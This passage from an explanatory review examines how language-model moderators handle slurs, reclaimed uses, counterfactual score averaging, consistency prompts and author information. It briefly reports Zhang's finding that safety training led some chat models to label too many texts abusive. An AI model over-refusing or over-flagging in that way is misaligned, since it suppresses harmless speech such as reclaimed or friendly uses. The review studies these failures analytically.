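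The definitions also changed how the models explained their answers. With the short prompt, models described reclaimed uses of the misogynistic slur with words such as "affectionately" and "playful". With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs converged on words from the supplied definition, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". The word "reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a use was *derogatory*. A moderator learns from such an explanation which rule the model was applying, but little about what in the post led to the answer.

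### Annotators and models answered different questions

Annotators were first asked to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, but the short prompt did not include this assumption. A model that understood the words could therefore still disagree with the annotators if it read a post as an outsider's attack.

The longer prompt told the models to assume that the author was a member of the group. It also called the model an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a content moderation assistant. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement that Chance and Chang attribute to the definitions. Testing a prompt with the assumption about the author but no definitions would help separate their effects.

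The source of the posts makes this problem worse. Of the 300 posts, 141 come from DynaHate, whose annotators wrote posts to fool a classifier. Such a post may mean something very different if we assume a member of the group wrote it, and a real platform often can't assume that.

Converting the outputs adds more uncertainty. LlamaGuard 3 may label a post unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur, and WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. WildGuard's result is a good reason not to use it on such posts, but it is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job.

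The models in Chance and Chang's audit, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, are also too old to be a good guide to the best models of late 2026. The four newer models that *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested on HateCheck were far more accurate than earlier ones. But HateCheck's short, clear posts are easier to classify than many of those in the audit, so good results on HateCheck don't settle how current models would do on the harder posts.

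### Using a slur and mentioning it

The sentence "He called me a [slur] on the bus" mentions a slur without using it against anyone. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that teaching systems to distinguish use from mention helps. Hartmann and colleagues cite the paper when they describe how Perspective labelled counter-speech as hateful.

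Kath and colleagues summarise a comparison by Zhang (2025) in which two early chat models, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, labelled too many texts abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few. Zhang attributes the over-labelling to safety training that teaches models to be cautious, and the under-labelling to training data in which most examples are negative. If so, two models given the same policy could still apply different thresholds.

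Chance and Chang's audit includes a harder test of context. The models had to choose which of eight contexts best described each use of a slur. The options included quotation, recollection, discussion of the slur itself and counter-speech. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Correct with category names only | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
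| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 23% | 30% |
| WildChat | 28% | 5% |

Definitions helped four of the five models, but even the best was wrong more than half the time. WildChat's performance collapsed because it began assigning almost every post to one of three categories. People find the task difficult too, and some categories overlap, since a person can quote a slur while recalling an incident. These figures don't measure the distinction between use and mention alone, because a model that confuses a quotation with a recollection has still detected that the writer is repeating someone else's word.

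### Averaging over edited copies

Instead of changing the prompt, a developer can change the post before the model sees it. Matton and colleagues' method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, uses an editor program to make one copy of a text for each value of a cue, such as "slur" and "neutral name". The model scores every copy, and the program averages the results:

**final score = sum over cue values s of w(s) × model's score for the copy with value s**

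The weights w(s) add up to 1. If they don't depend on which version the author wrote, the final score doesn't either. The method needs no labelled data and no access to the model's parameters, so it would suit a platform that rents its moderation model from another company.

Matton and colleagues consider two main ways to weight the copies. The simpler one gives every copy the same weight. In theory, the best choice is to weight each copy by how often its cue value accompanies that content in the training data. People outside the developer usually can't look up this frequency, so Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability that the language model assigns to each copy's text. They use three checks to determine whether these estimates are reliable enough to use instead of equal weights.

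They tested the method on six open-weight models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model graded a maths solution that came with a user's opinion of whether it was correct, and the opinion was the misleading cue. In the other, the model had to tell from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the cue. Where the researchers fine-tuned the models, they made the cue a strong guide to the label in training. The test data reversed that link for every model. The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

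| Task | Model | No averaging | With averaging | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Fine-tuned on texts and labels | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths | Fine-tuned on labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths | Not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation | Fine-tuned on texts and labels | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Fine-tuned on labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
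| Occupation | Not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

Averaging often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data, and once did better. The results without fine-tuning are the most relevant to a platform that uses a general-purpose model. In those results, averaging helped a lot on the maths task, where the user's opinion had swayed the models heavily, and only a little on the occupation task, where gender had less influence. Neither task is hate speech detection, and both cues are easier to edit than a slur. For example, a program can swap one opinion for another without affecting whether a solution is correct.

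### What averaging would do to a slur

The earlier example, in which a slur appears in 30% of hateful posts and 3% of harmless ones, shows what to expect. Suppose that an editor can write both versions of each post:

| Post | Score with the slur | Score without it | Equal weights | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as a reclaimed use | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Implicitly hateful | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

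With a threshold of 0.5, both kinds of average classify both posts correctly. The ideal weights exactly recover the probabilities based on content alone. Equal weights rank the posts correctly but give scores that are too high to read as probabilities.

The ideal weights would be difficult to use in practice. A slur is rare even among hateful posts in this example, so nearly all the weight goes to the version without it. One of the checks flags a median weight above 0.8 for one version. On a platform where most posts are harmless, the ideal weights would trigger that check, and the program would switch to equal weights.

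The result is worse when the slur is the whole attack. If a model correctly gives "You are a [slur]" a score of 0.95 and "You are a Muslim" a score of 0.05, averaging the scores with equal weights gives both posts 0.50. A strong pairing penalty has the same effect during training. Averaging leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can apply it only to some posts. But choosing those posts requires knowing whether the slur is the attack, which is part of what the moderator has to decide.

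Inserting a slur into a post that has none can also change the post's meaning. "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" doesn't name a group, so the editor would have to guess which slur to insert and might turn a veiled insult into an open one. Adding a slur to a remark about a mosque could make a harmless post hateful. A developer could instead edit only the posts that contain slurs, replacing each slur with a neutral name for the group. That would reduce false positives but wouldn't help detect hateful posts that contain no slurs.

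### Asking a model for equal scores

Another way to correct a model after training is to show it several versions of a sentence at once and ask it to score them consistently. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for implicit hate. Its method, FairToT, swaps the group named in a sentence and compares the model's scores. If the scores differ too much, a second prompt tells the model to ignore which group is named and to keep all its scores within 0.02 of each other.

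In the paper's example, a model scores versions of a sentence about Black people, white people and immigrants at 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82. After the second prompt, the scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. The smaller differences don't show that the model's judgement has improved, because the prompt included instructions to make the scores nearly equal and to add small offsets so they wouldn't be identical.

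The rule for when to intervene also seems too strict. It combines two measures of variation and calls for the second prompt when the result reaches 0.35:

**risk = 0.5 × (variance between groups, capped at 0.25) / 0.25 + 0.5 × average variance between sentences**

Under the published formula, the example would almost certainly not trigger the correction it illustrates. The variance of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 is about 0.006, which adds only 0.013 to the risk. To trigger the correction, the second measure would have to be about 0.67, which would require the effect of naming a group to vary greatly from one sentence to the next.

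FairToT swaps group names. Using it for slurs would repeat the problem with "You are a [slur]" and "You are a Muslim", because the prompt would demand equal scores for two sentences that should be scored differently.

### The same words from different speakers

Some errors remain even if a model understands every word and follows its policy perfectly, because a moderator that sees only the text must give identical texts the same score. Suppose that 100 posts greet someone with the same words, including a slur. In 80 of them, members of the targeted group are greeting friends, and in 20, outsiders are attacking someone. Allowing all 100 posts misses 20 attacks, while flagging them all removes 80 friendly greetings. No training method, prompt or larger model can reduce the errors below 20 without more information.

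Researchers have begun to test whether information about a post's author helps. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026), Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues describe a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in tweets. One task provided only the tweets. The other added the users' biographies where available, for Italian and Spanish tweets but not English ones.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes an entry to the second task that used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge from each tweet and biography whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. Tedeschini and Fasulo trained one network to predict these judgements and combined it with another that detects reclaimed slurs. For comparison, they trained a single network on the same tweets and biographies without the judgements.

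Modelling the author separately did not help. Macro-F1 on the development data was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the simpler network, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Both systems had the biographies as input, so this result doesn't show whether biographies help. On the official test, the combined system scored 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, while another team that used only the tweets scored 0.84 and 0.71. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models, but it gives no sign of a large benefit from biographies.

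One likely reason is that many users don't mention the relevant part of their identity in their biographies. In one Spanish tweet, the author cheerfully reports waking up more of a [slur] than on other days. The annotators counted the slur as reclaimed, but the author's biography gives only a profession and a city.

A weak guess about identity can also cause more errors than it prevents. In the example of the 100 greetings, suppose that a system tells members of the group from outsiders correctly 75% of the time. If it flags everyone it takes for an outsider, it catches 15 of the 20 attacks but wrongly flags 20 of the 80 friendly greetings. With the 5 missed attacks, it makes 25 errors, compared with 20 from allowing everything. Tedeschini and Fasulo's network matched DeepSeek's judgements, which were themselves guesses, 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.

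Even knowing a speaker's identity wouldn't settle every case, because members of a group sometimes use slurs against that group to demean each other. An exemption based on profile biographies would also be easy to abuse, since anyone can claim an identity in one. Guessing people's sexual orientation puts their privacy at risk, especially if they have chosen not to reveal it. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the dangers of stereotyping and misclassification, and say that they used the guesses only to train the network and never reported them for individual users.

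A moderator can also miss hate when it lacks context. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption combines a reference to the six million Jews killed in the Holocaust with an emoji that some people use as code for Jews. It contains no slur, and a moderator that reads only the words may not recognise that it celebrates mass murder.

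Hartmann and colleagues recommend that moderation tools accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation, and report when it is missing instead of scoring the text without it. They acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about people who may already be vulnerable. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only in cases that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the others to human reviewers. The reviewers would also need to see the conversation, because a person who reads only the text can't tell the 80 greetings from the 20 attacks either.
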